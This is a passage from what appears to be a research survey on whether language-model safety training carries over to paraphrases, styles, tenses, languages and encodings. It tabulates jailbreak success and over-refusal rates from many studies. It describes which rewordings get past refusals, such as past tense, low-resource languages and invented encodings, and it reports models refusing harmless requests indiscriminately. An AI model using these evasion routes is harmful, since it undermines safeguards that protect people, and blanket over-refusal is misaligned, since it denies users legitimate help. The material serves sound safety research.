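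Li, Tan and colleagues trained one copy further on 210 phrasings of the ten tasks. A control copy went through the same number of training steps on the same demonstrations, but with the original instructions only. They also kept back a set of phrasings in a different register, with polite openings and filler words:

| Version | Original instruction | Paraphrases in training | Withheld phrasings |
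|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

Paraphrasing lowered the control's score by 32.0 points, and the withheld phrasings lowered it by 26.4 points. Neither measurably lowered the augmented copy's score. A second training run gave similar results.

The augmented copy did 32.8 points better than the control on the trained phrasings and 27.2 points better on the withheld ones, a transfer ratio of 0.83. This ratio understates the transfer because the withheld phrasings were easier to begin with, and after training no measurable gap remained on either set.

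Li, Tan and colleagues also measured the drop in score for each type of rewording. Structural rewrites lowered the original model's score by 48.0 points and the augmented copy's by 2.4. Typos and odd capitalisation, which were not in the training data, lowered the original's score by 28.8 points and the copy's by 6.8. So about three quarters of that drop disappeared without training on these changes, though some of the items with typos also had new wording, which training did cover. The remaining 6.8-point drop is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of types tested.

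A robot could become insensitive to wording by ignoring its instructions and guessing the task from the scene. Li, Tan and colleagues checked for this by giving the robot the instruction for a different task. The augmented copy then completed the original task in only 2.8% of attempts, compared with 2.4% before training, so it was still following the instruction. This check serves the same purpose as sending harmless requests to a model that has learned to refuse.

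Adding a consistency term to the augmentation brought no measurable benefit, although it had helped in the reward-model experiment. The paraphrases had already removed almost all of the penalty, so there was little left for the term to reduce.

The task was in some ways easier than safety training. The withheld phrasings described ten tasks that the model had already practised, each in about 21 other phrasings. A chatbot has to recognise unfamiliar harmful requests in unfamiliar wordings, which combines the new-content and new-variant tests. The paraphrases also came from a narrow source, since language models from one company wrote and checked them all. One researcher reviewed 240 of them and thought that 78 changed the task, but leaving those out did not materially change the measured effects of paraphrasing.

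### Are natural rewordings one family?

If safety training transferred easily across natural rewordings, a developer could train on a convenient sample of paraphrases and expect protection against most others. The robot experiment supports easy transfer for synonyms, rearranged sentences and polite phrasing. Zhou and colleagues' results are also compatible with it, since simple paraphrases did not raise the average rate of unsafe replies across the five models.

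Protection carries over less consistently to rewordings that change the style or apparent purpose of a text. On new styles, six guard models kept roughly two thirds of their improvement on average, but one of them kept none. Safety examples in mixed styles protected much better against harmful requests for lists than against harmful requests in Shakespearean English. Refusals that worked in the present tense failed badly in the past tense, even though the two forms may differ by only a few words. The amount of text that changes is therefore a poor guide to how well protection will carry over, just as the visual similarity of two distortions was a poor guide for images.

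One possible reason is that a model can learn during training to treat certain styles and tenses as evidence of harmless intent, because requests for poems and questions about history are usually harmless. Swapping one synonym for another provides much less evidence of this kind. If this is right, safety training should include harmful requests in the forms that users most often use for harmless purposes, as SafeStyle does for fine-tuning data. It should also include harmless requests in those forms, or the model may learn to associate the forms with harm and decline poems and history questions.

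Testing for that side effect requires pairs of harmless requests that differ only in wording. A developer could start with the roughly 10,000 prompts in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), which are grouped into clusters of near-equivalent requests. The developer could train on some kinds of rewording, hold out others, and count the clusters in which the model answers some requests and refuses others, before and after training.

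## Does safety training in some languages carry over to others?

Translation can change every word of a request, and even its alphabet, without changing its meaning. Unlike a switch to poetry or the past tense, it gives little sign of the user's purpose, since someone who writes to a chatbot in Bengali usually does so because they speak Bengali, not to get around its safeguards.

### The gap in 2023 and now

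For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages used in pretraining. High-resource languages each make up more than 1%, medium-resource languages 0.1–1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%.

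GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies to 0.6% of the requests in English, 4.3% in the high-resource languages, 11.3% in the medium-resource ones and 14.9% in the low-resource ones. The rates for GPT-4 were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. For 27.3% of the requests, GPT-4 gave an unsafe reply in at least one of the nine languages.

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 50 English examples and their translations into the nine languages. About a third of the examples were harmful requests with safe replies. The average rate of unsafe replies in the nine languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Increasing the share of safety examples made the model safer but less accurate on general tests. Because the training covered every language in the test, this experiment can't show whether protection carries over to languages left out of training.

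Some current models have almost closed the gap. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and on translated versions of them. They also counted refusals of harmless requests with similar wording:

| Model | Attack success, original English | Attack success, translated | Over-refusal |
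|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

A model's safety score in English is a poor guide to its scores in other languages. GPT-OSS and Olmo both had perfect scores in English, but translated requests succeeded far more often against Olmo. The translated requests had also been rewritten to some extent, which could explain part of the gap between English and the other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues report a fairer comparison for a smaller model, Olmo-3-7B, with English requests rewritten in the same way. Attacks on it succeeded 1.3% of the time in English and 21.5% of the time on average across all 60 test languages.

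The effect of language on refusals also depends on whether the request uses a jailbreak. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages and found that in high-resource languages the models were safer against plain harmful requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Training on 44 languages and testing on 16 more

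Neuwinger and colleagues then built safety training data in 44 languages from 2,000 harmful English requests. For each request, a language model replaced the harmful details with blanks, translated the resulting template, and filled the blanks in the new language, sometimes with harmful details and sometimes with harmless ones. The training data therefore contains harmful and harmless requests with almost the same wording. Some of these requests mention local groups, institutions or events. Other language models checked the results.

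Local versions of the requests matter because people in different countries ask about different things. Local and general versions with otherwise identical wording succeeded about equally often against the models tested. But fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in at least one version succeeded in both.

Training had two stages. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and a large amount of general instruction data, which made up about three quarters of the mixture. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. Each cell below gives the score before training, after the first stage and after the second. Attack success and over-refusal are averages over the 60 test languages, and the maths score is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems:

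| Model | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo became much safer but refused about a fifth of the harmless requests. The measured over-refusal rates are probably too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

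Maths scores fell by 7–16 points, but Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the general instruction data rather than the safety data. One of their comparisons supports this. They fine-tuned the base version of Apertus-v1.5, which had been through pretraining but no instruction training. Its maths score fell from 67.6% to 58.0% with the full mixture, but only to 66.8% with the safety data alone. For the older Apertus, however, the loss was about 5 points in both cases.

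Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from the training data. On Llama, attack success fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained languages and from 16.0% to 2.1% in the held-out ones. The transfer ratio, which is the drop in the held-out languages divided by the drop in the trained ones, was 0.99. On Apertus-8B, attack success fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained languages and from 11.0% to 2.3% in the held-out ones, a ratio of 0.96. By comparison, the best image augmentations kept about 0.6 of their improvement on dissimilar corruptions.

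Olmo's ratio was only 0.55, mainly because attack success started lower in its held-out languages. Attack success ended at about 3% in both groups.

The test requests came from a different source than the training requests, so the models faced new content as well as new languages. But the same template method produced both sets, so the models might have learned to recognise its style. On Deng and colleagues' human translations, Llama's average rate outside English fell from 3.3% to 0.9%, which makes style recognition less likely to be the whole explanation. However, eight of the nine languages in that test were in the training data.

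Safety training can carry over poorly to individual languages even when the average result is good. Apertus-8B improved only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. In the other 14 held-out languages, it averaged 1.4% after training, close to the 1.1% in trained languages.

Responses to harmless requests in the held-out languages help show what the models learned. In Georgian, Apertus-8B's attack success rate fell from 13.7% to 1.3%, while its over-refusal rate barely changed, from 5.6% to 5.3%. This is what we would expect if refusals depend on a shared representation of meaning. In Bosnian, Olmo's attack success rate fell from 31.0% to 1.5%, but its over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 28.3%, so some of its protection probably came from refusing more requests of all kinds. Some of the over-refusal rates for single languages are based on few replies.

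### Other experiments that held languages out

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained models to refuse harmful requests in some of 12 European languages and tested them in all 12. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that had been deliberately altered not to refuse, so attacks succeeded around 60–70% of the time before training. This makes the effect of the new training easy to see. But the original models had already learned to refuse, so the new training may have partly restored that ability, which could be easier than teaching it from scratch.

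They conclude that training in English alone is not enough. This was true of their 70-billion-parameter model, which still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training. The 8-billion-parameter model gave slightly fewer harmful replies after English-only training (2.5% on average) than after training on all 12 languages (3.5%), even though the second dataset was 12 times as large. It often refused in English when the user had written in another language, which is safe but less helpful.

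Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained on four languages and tested on those and six others. Their method, a form of consistency training, uses two copies of the model. One receives a translated request together with its English version and reasons about it in English. The other receives only the translated request and is trained to match the first copy's reply.

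The table compares the experiments. For all but the template study, the averages and ratios follow from the published rates for each language or group of languages:

| Experiment | Trained languages | Held-out languages | Relatedness and script | Attack success, trained (%) | Attack success, held out (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuwinger and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 16 | Mostly related, two new scripts | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 0.99 |
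| Same, Apertus-8B | 44 | 16 | As above | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 0.96 |
| Same, Olmo-3-7B | 44 | 16 | As above | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 0.55 |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues, 8B | English | 11 European | Mostly distant relatives, same script | 74.7 → 0.9 | 58.0 → 2.7 | 0.75 |
| Same, 70B | English | 11 European | As above | 81.1 → 0.1 | 66.7 → 5.6 | 0.75 |
| Same, 8B | English, German and four Romance | Four Slavic, two Baltic | Distant relatives, same script | 59.8 → 2.6 | 59.0 → 3.9 | 0.96 |
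| Same, 70B | As above | As above | As above | 67.2 → 0.6 | 68.7 → 5.2 | 0.95 |
| Qin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili, Javanese | Mostly unrelated, two new scripts | 9.7 → 1.0 | 28.9 → 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Same, Qwen3-8B | As above | As above | As above | 13.7 → 2.1 | 27.0 → 15.1 | 1.0 |

Most of the ratios are high, but they are a bad way to rank the experiments. Llama-3-8B has a ratio of 2.8 because the held-out languages had much more room to improve. In another experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues, training the 8B model on Latvian alone gave a ratio of 0.83, higher than the 0.75 for English. But attacks in the other 11 languages still succeeded 22.0% of the time after Latvian training, compared with 2.7% after English training.

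Qin and colleagues' results also depend on the training method. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies in the four languages reduced Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 10.8% to 0.6% in Thai, but only from 69.5% to 50.8% in Swahili. Their own method reduced the Swahili rate to 6.0% or less. However, the ordinary fine-tuning also badly damaged the model, lowering its score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%, so it isn't a fair example of what translated safety data can do.

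Guard models can also do nearly as well in languages they were not trained on. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, trained a small guard model on 13 languages and tested it on 11 other, low-resource languages. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The larger version scored 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in the held-out languages. These results don't include scores from before training, so they can't be used to calculate a transfer ratio.

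When training a reasoning model, a developer can translate the model's written reasoning as well as the requests. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, fine-tuned a small model that reasons in the user's language. Its average safety rate over five languages was 37% before training and 66% after training on English examples. The rate was 81% when the training requests were in all five languages but the reasoning stayed in English, and 83% when both were translated, so most of the extra gain came from translating the requests. Only the English-only version tests whether safety carries over to languages left out of training, because the other two were trained on requests in every test language.

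Later fine-tuning can also weaken protection in other languages. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data made models up to four times as likely to comply with harmful prompts, depending on the training and testing languages. A developer who rechecks the model only in English could miss a loss of protection in other languages.

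### Does pretraining explain the transfer?

Safety training in some languages should carry over to any language the model reads well if pretraining has taught it to represent meaning in a similar way across languages. If the training carries over only through overlapping wording, related languages that share a script would benefit more than others.

In the template study, safety training carried over to Georgian, Armenian and Basque, and shared words and letters can't explain much of this. No trained language uses the Georgian or Armenian alphabet, and neither Georgian nor Basque is related to any trained language. Attack success on Llama fell from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian, from 8.3% to 2.3% in Armenian and from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque. Apertus-8B improved similarly in all three.

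Safety training does carry over slightly better to related languages. Bansal and Mishra trained one guard on Hindi and another on Chinese. On six languages of India and its neighbours, the Hindi guard scored 86.3 and the Chinese guard 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese guard scored higher by less than a point. A guard trained on both Hindi and Chinese outscored the two single-language guards on both groups.

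The amount of text available in the training language seems to matter more than how closely the languages are related. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on one language at a time, English and French protected the other languages best, and Lithuanian and Latvian worst. Lithuanian is Latvian's closest living relative, yet attack success in Latvian was 13.8% after training on Lithuanian and 6.2% after training on English. Relatedness still had some effect, since Lithuanian was third-best at protecting Latvian but second-worst overall. Similarly, Bansal and Mishra's Hindi guard scored 86.1 on Sindhi, a low-resource relative of Hindi, while a guard trained on Sindhi itself scored 85.6.

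These results fit the pretraining explanation, because a model should have stronger links between meaning and wording in languages that are common in its pretraining data. Studies of model internals also fit this explanation. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found safety pathways that several languages share. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that an internal refusal signal taken from English or Belarusian works across languages, while signals taken from Bashkir and Tajik do not.

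But machine translation also tends to be worse for low-resource languages, so training on them may work poorly because the examples are poor. None of these experiments changed the models' pretraining data. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without texts that link one language to the others, much as researchers removed drawings from CLIP's training images.

Links from pretraining are also not enough. Before the extra training, Olmo-3-7B rarely gave harmful replies in English but often did in other languages. Training on 44 languages then protected it in 16 others. This resembles the simple model in which each added form shifts weight from wording to meaning. The European experiments give that idea mixed support. In the six Slavic and Baltic languages, training on six languages instead of English alone lowered the 70B model's attack success rate from 9.1% to 5.2%, but raised the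 8B model's from 3.3% to 3.9%. The six-language dataset was also six times as large, so the 70B model's improvement may come from the extra data rather than the variety of languages.

### Mixed languages and failures to understand

Many bilingual people switch languages within a sentence, and a model trained on each language separately may have had no training in refusing harmful requests written that way. The evidence is thin but fairly encouraging. Bansal and Mishra's guards, trained on texts in one language at a time, scored 92–93 on a set of requests that mix languages. Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9 and DuoGuard, another small multilingual guard, scored 53.1. Zhou and colleagues tested five chatbots and found that mixing English and Chinese did not significantly raise the rate of unsafe replies in any of them.

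In low-resource languages, it is harder to tell whether a model is safe or just unable to give a relevant, coherent reply. Deng and colleagues sorted replies into safe, unsafe and invalid (irrelevant or incoherent), and counted only the unsafe ones as failures. By that measure Llama 2 was the safest of the three open models they tested, but it also gave many more invalid replies.

Qin and colleagues used the same three categories but counted invalid replies as successful attacks. After their training, Qwen3-8B had an attack success rate of 63.8% in Swahili, but 57.1% of the replies were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe. The model usually reasoned safely in English and then failed to write a sensible answer in Swahili. Swahili also accounts for most of the 15.1% average attack success rate in held-out languages. In Javanese, by contrast, invalid replies were rare, and attack success still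 fell only from 19.7% to 17.5%.

Training can also make a model less safe by teaching it to answer in a language it previously handled poorly. In the template study, Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. This is possibly because Olmo could barely write Amharic at first, and the training taught it to answer in Amharic more effectively than it taught it to refuse. Li and colleagues invented a form of writing and saw a similar rise when they taught it to models. Counting refusals, harmful answers and invalid replies separately, before and after training, would show whether this explains the Amharic result.

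## Does safety training on encoded requests carry over to other encodings?

Refusals carried over well between languages, probably because pretraining teaches a model to connect sentences that mean the same thing. A model gets much less of this training with encodings than with a language like French, which has millions of web pages. Anyone can invent a new encoding in a minute, and a capable model can often follow it after a short explanation. Encodings are therefore a harder test of whether refusals depend on meaning.

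### A precedent from machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, ran an early version of this test on systems that translate French, German and Czech into English. They trained a system on text with one kind of spelling noise and tested it on others. The noise consisted of shuffled letters (either throughout a word or only between its first and last letters), simulated typing slips, and real mistakes from sources such as language learners' essays.

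The table gives results for French in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. The system trained on clean text scored 42.5 on clean text.

| Training text | Whole word shuffled | Middle shuffled | Keyboard slips | Human mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.7 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Middle shuffled | 3.4 | 42.2 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Whole word shuffled | 39.7 | 39.1 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
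| Keyboard slips | 1.1 | 8.7 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human mistakes | 1.0 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Whole word shuffled and keyboard slips | 39.1 | 38.9 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Whole word shuffled, keyboard slips and human mistakes | 36.6 | 36.7 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on fully shuffled words protected almost completely against the milder shuffle, which always keeps a word's first and last letters in place, but training on the milder shuffle gave almost no protection against the full one. A full shuffle sometimes leaves those two letters in place by chance, so training on it includes some examples of the milder one. This fits the finding for images that a classifier needs at least a few training examples close to the test distortion.

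Training on shuffled letters, keyboard slips or human mistakes did little to protect against the other kinds of error. Training on words with shuffled letters and keyboard slips together raised the score on human mistakes by 1.3 points, compared with 18.6 points for training on human mistakes directly. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German mistakes and found that 34% came from how words sound and 32% were missing letters, neither of which their artificial noise imitated.

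*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found, on the same benchmark, that training on artificial noise made a newer kind of translation system significantly more robust to text with many natural misspellings. So the poor transfer to human mistakes in 2017 was not inevitable, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results differed.

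These systems were also trained from scratch on at most 235,000 sentence pairs per language. A large language model has already learned a great deal about language before safety training begins.

### Training refusals in one format at a time

Long and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on refusals. They devised eight encodings and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

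Each training set used a single format and contained 300 harmful requests paired with refusals and 810 harmless general-knowledge questions paired with ordinary answers. The harmless questions were meant to keep the model from refusing everything in that format. Long and colleagues then tested each of the eight fine-tuned models on all eight formats, and human annotators judged whether the replies were harmful.

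Attacks succeeded 1–8% of the time in the trained format and 23–75% of the time in the other seven. Attacks on the model trained on format 1 succeeded 75–98% of the time in four variants that changed only a small detail of that format.

Training on more formats did not make the model safe in a format left out of training. After training on formats 2 to 8, the model gave harmful answers to 2–7% of requests in those formats, but to 76% of requests in format 1. Long and colleagues conclude that this kind of safety training teaches the model to refuse based on narrow surface patterns instead of the meaning of a request.

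### Comparing the results with the untuned model

Long and colleagues also published success rates for the same model before fine-tuning, but did not compare them with the results afterwards. The averages and transfer ratios below follow from their figures:

| Format | Before tuning (%) | After tuning on this format (%) | After tuning on another format, average and range (%) | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
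| 1 | 91 | 2 | 46 (42–51) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 66 | 2 | 32 (26–37) | 0.53 |
| 3 | 80 | 4 | 35 (28–40) | 0.59 |
| 4 | 84 | 3 | 26 (23–29) | 0.72 |
| 5 | 74 | 6 | 47 (41–51) | 0.40 |
| 6 | 51 | 8 | 50 (47–53) | 0.02 |
| 7 | 55 | 2 | 69 (65–72) | −0.26 |
| 8 | 25 | 1 | 72 (68–75) | −1.95 |
| Average | 66 | 3.5 | 47 | 0.30 |

On average, about 30% of the protection carried over. This is similar to the ratio of 0.33 for Stylized-ImageNet on dissimilar image corruptions, but far below the ratios near 1 for some of the language experiments.

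The average combines very different results across formats. In formats 1 to 5, training on a different format reduced the success rate by roughly 40–70% as much as training on the format itself. In format 6 it made no difference. In formats 7 and 8 it made the model less safe, and in format 8 the success rate nearly tripled whichever other format the model had trained on. Without formats 7 and 8, the overall ratio would be 0.50.

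The "before" column uses SALAD-Bench, the public set of harmful requests that also supplied the training requests. Long and colleagues do not say whether they tested the tuned models on this set or on AdvBench, the other set they used. With AdvBench as the baseline, the overall ratio is 0.32, so the choice matters little for the average. Long and colleagues also do not say whether they removed the 300 training requests from the test. If they did not, the 1–8% rates may partly reflect requests the models had already seen.

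The choice of training format had little effect on the held-out results. Every tuned model had an average success rate between 43% and 50% on the seven formats it had not trained on. Success rates varied much more between test formats, from 26% for format 4 to 72% for format 8.

Most of the change on held-out formats must come from something that all eight training sets had in common, because models were not consistently safer on formats similar to the one they were trained on. Formats 2 and 3, which follow nearly the same principle, show a faint sign that similarity helps. After training on format 2, attacks in format 3 succeeded 28% of the time, compared with an average of 36% after training on one of the other six formats. After training on format 3, attacks in format 2 succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 33%. Formats 5 and 6 are also closely related, but training on either one did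 not protect against the other noticeably better than training on unrelated formats did.

The results for format 1 are hard to reconcile. Training on any one of the other formats lowered the success rate of format 1 attacks from 91% to 42–51%, but training on all seven lowered it only to 76%, about a sixth of the drop from training on format 1 directly. If each added format shifted some weight from wording to meaning, as in the simple model of shared meaning, training on seven formats should have protected better than training on one. Training on format 1 also seems to have protected against slight variants of that format less than against most of the unrelated formats.

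The seven-format result may be due to the combined training set containing many more harmless encoded questions with helpful answers, but Long and colleagues do not give the size of that set. The tests may also have used different requests. Until someone repeats these runs, the exact figures for format 1 deserve less trust than the broader finding that training worked very well on the trained formats and much less well on other formats.

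### What the missing control could change

Each training set contained almost three times as many helpful answers as refusals, all in encoded text. The model may therefore have learned both to refuse harmful requests in the format it was trained on and to answer encoded questions in general. If answering carried over to other formats more than refusing did, that would explain why the model became less safe on formats 7 and 8.

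The annotators counted irrelevant replies as failed attacks, so some attacks may have failed because the model could not follow the format well. This is most likely for format 8, where the success rate before tuning was 25%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B had an average success rate of only 34% across the eight formats, about half that of the 70B model, which also suggests that a model's ability to follow the formats limits how often attacks succeed.

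A control model trained on the 810 harmless answers in each format, but on no refusals, could separate the two lessons. If this control had an average success rate of 80%, the refusals would account for a fall of 33 points on held-out formats and 76.5 points on trained ones, a transfer ratio of 0.43. If its rate were 50%, the falls would be 3 and 46.5 points, and the ratio 0.06. In that case, most of the apparent protection on held-out formats would come from a side effect of the fine-tuning, such as less willingness to follow the instructions that accompany an encoded request.

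Li and colleagues provide some evidence that practice in answering encoded text weakens safety in that form. When they taught Llama3-8B their invented form of writing, they varied the share of harmful examples in the training data. Unsafe responses in the new form could become more common even when all the training examples were harmless, and they often increased further with more harmful examples. The true transfer of refusals in the experiment by Long and colleagues could therefore be higher than 0.3. But Li and colleagues trained on about 33 million tokens (pieces of words), far more than 1,110 short examples would contain, and their model was learning to read the form for the first time.

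Comparing these results with those for translation is also harder because the multilingual training by Neuwinger and colleagues was much larger and more varied than training on one to seven formats. Encodings may really transfer less well than languages, as the pretraining explanation predicts, but some of the gap between 0.3 and nearly 1 could come from the smaller and narrower training. Long and colleagues list their use of a single model and method as a limitation.

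### A contrary result, at a price

Another experiment achieved almost perfect transfer between encodings, but the model became nearly useless. In *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmful requests in one encoding, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on three others. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

| Test | No training (%) | 1 epoch (%) | 2 epochs (%) | 3 epochs (%) |
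|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, trained encoding | 75.8 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, held-out encoding A | 69.8 | 39.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Attack success, held-out encoding B | 75.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attack success, held-out encoding C | 68.6 | 55.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless prompts accepted | 93.4 | 69.2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

After one epoch of training, the average attack success rate on the three held-out encodings had fallen from 71.1% to 45.5%, a transfer ratio of 0.41. After two epochs the ratio was 0.94, but the model had learned to refuse nearly everything, accepting fewer than 2% of harmless prompts.

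The researchers call this trade-off unavoidable, but their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. They describe training only on attacks paired with refusals, so the model had no examples of requests it should answer. The harmless prompts also shared keywords with the harmful ones, which makes them harder to recognize as harmless than everyday requests. In the past-tense experiment, adding ordinary conversations to the training data greatly reduced over-refusal but also weakened protection somewhat.

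Even the ratio of 0.41 may overstate how far protection spread between encodings. The attacks combined an encoding with a particular way of framing the request, and the framing was the same in training and testing. A model could therefore have learned to refuse requests with that framing, regardless of the encoding.

### Refusing the encoding instead of the request

Some models already refuse encoded requests indiscriminately, before anyone trains them on encodings specifically. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They sent each request in plain English and in an encoding that all four models could read. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused:

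| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 |

The four models refused 91–99% of harmful encoded requests, so they look almost equally safe unless a tester also sends harmless ones. Qwen still distinguished harmful from harmless requests fairly well, while Llama refused both kinds at the same rate. Mistral refused only 38% of harmful requests in plain English, so its 91% refusal rate in the encoding is surely due more to the unusual form than to better recognition of harm.

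Zhang and colleagues measure this with the harm gap:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

Llama's harm gap fell from 82 points in plain English to 0 in the first encoding, and Qwen's fell from 81 to 61. The gap depends on the encoding as well as the model. In a second encoding, Llama's gap was 18 points and Qwen's was 77. Mistral refused every request in the second encoding because it could not read them.

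An encoded request usually comes with instructions that tell the model about the encoding, and these instructions can trigger refusals on their own. When Zhang and colleagues put the same instructions around unencoded text, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%. Qwen's rose only from 11% to 12%, so the altered characters accounted for nearly all of the increase in its refusals when requests were encoded.

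In the eight-format experiment, Long and colleagues used the same general instructions with every format. If the training requests included these instructions, a model trained on any one format could have learned to treat them as a warning sign. Success rates on the other formats would then fall by about the same amount whichever format was used in training, much as they did for formats 1 to 5. This would not explain why slight variants of format 1, which came with similar instructions, still succeeded at least 75% of the time.

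Long and colleagues did not report how often their tuned models refused harmless encoded questions. The 810 harmless examples make blanket refusal in the trained format less likely, but only a measurement could rule it out. Measuring the harm gap on held-out formats would show whether the partial protection came from recognising harmful requests or from refusing encoded text more often in general.

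### Can training in plain language help?

Developers train models mostly on ordinary requests, so it matters whether improvements there reach encoded ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of its training. The first stage is fine-tuning on example replies, the second is DPO and the third is reinforcement learning. Each cell shows the percentage of requests refused:

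| After stage | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 45 | 99 | 79 |
| DPO | 96 | 17 | 90 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96 | 16 | 94 | 48 |

From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose by 25 points in plain English, from 55 to 80, and by 26 points in the encoding, from 20 to 46. Zhang and colleagues stress that the encoded gap stayed about 34 points below the plain English gap. The transfer ratio is still encouraging, because the encoding improved as much as plain English did. The large mixture of training data may have included some encoded text, though, so this isn't a strict held-out test.

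The two gaps grew mostly at different stages of training. Almost all of the improvement in plain English came with DPO, which raised the plain-English gap by 24 points and the encoded gap by only 9. Most of the improvement in the encoding came during reinforcement learning, when the plain-English gap barely moved. This suggests that the improvements in plain English did not each simply carry over to the encoded form.

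Nearly all the progress also came from answering more harmless requests. The model already refused 99% of harmful encoded requests after the first stage, so refusals had little room to improve. The experiment shows that general training can make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in an encoding, but it can't show whether refusals would spread to an encoding where the model was unsafe to begin with.

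In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests written in plain language, using up to 5,000 such requests and 30,000 harmless ones. The model then reliably refused ordinary harmful requests but did poorly against four kinds of jailbreak, including a cipher-style prompt.

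Wang and colleagues next sampled up to 128 random replies to each request and scored the model on the safest one. By this lenient measure, attack success with the cipher-style prompt fell below 10%. They conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs to refuse, but that ordinary refusal training does not get it to use that knowledge consistently.

With 128 tries, however, a model that rarely refuses can still be likely to refuse at least once. If it refused with a probability of 2% on each try, and the tries were independent, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. The result shows that the model could refuse, but not that it usually recognised the harm, and a user normally sees only one reply.

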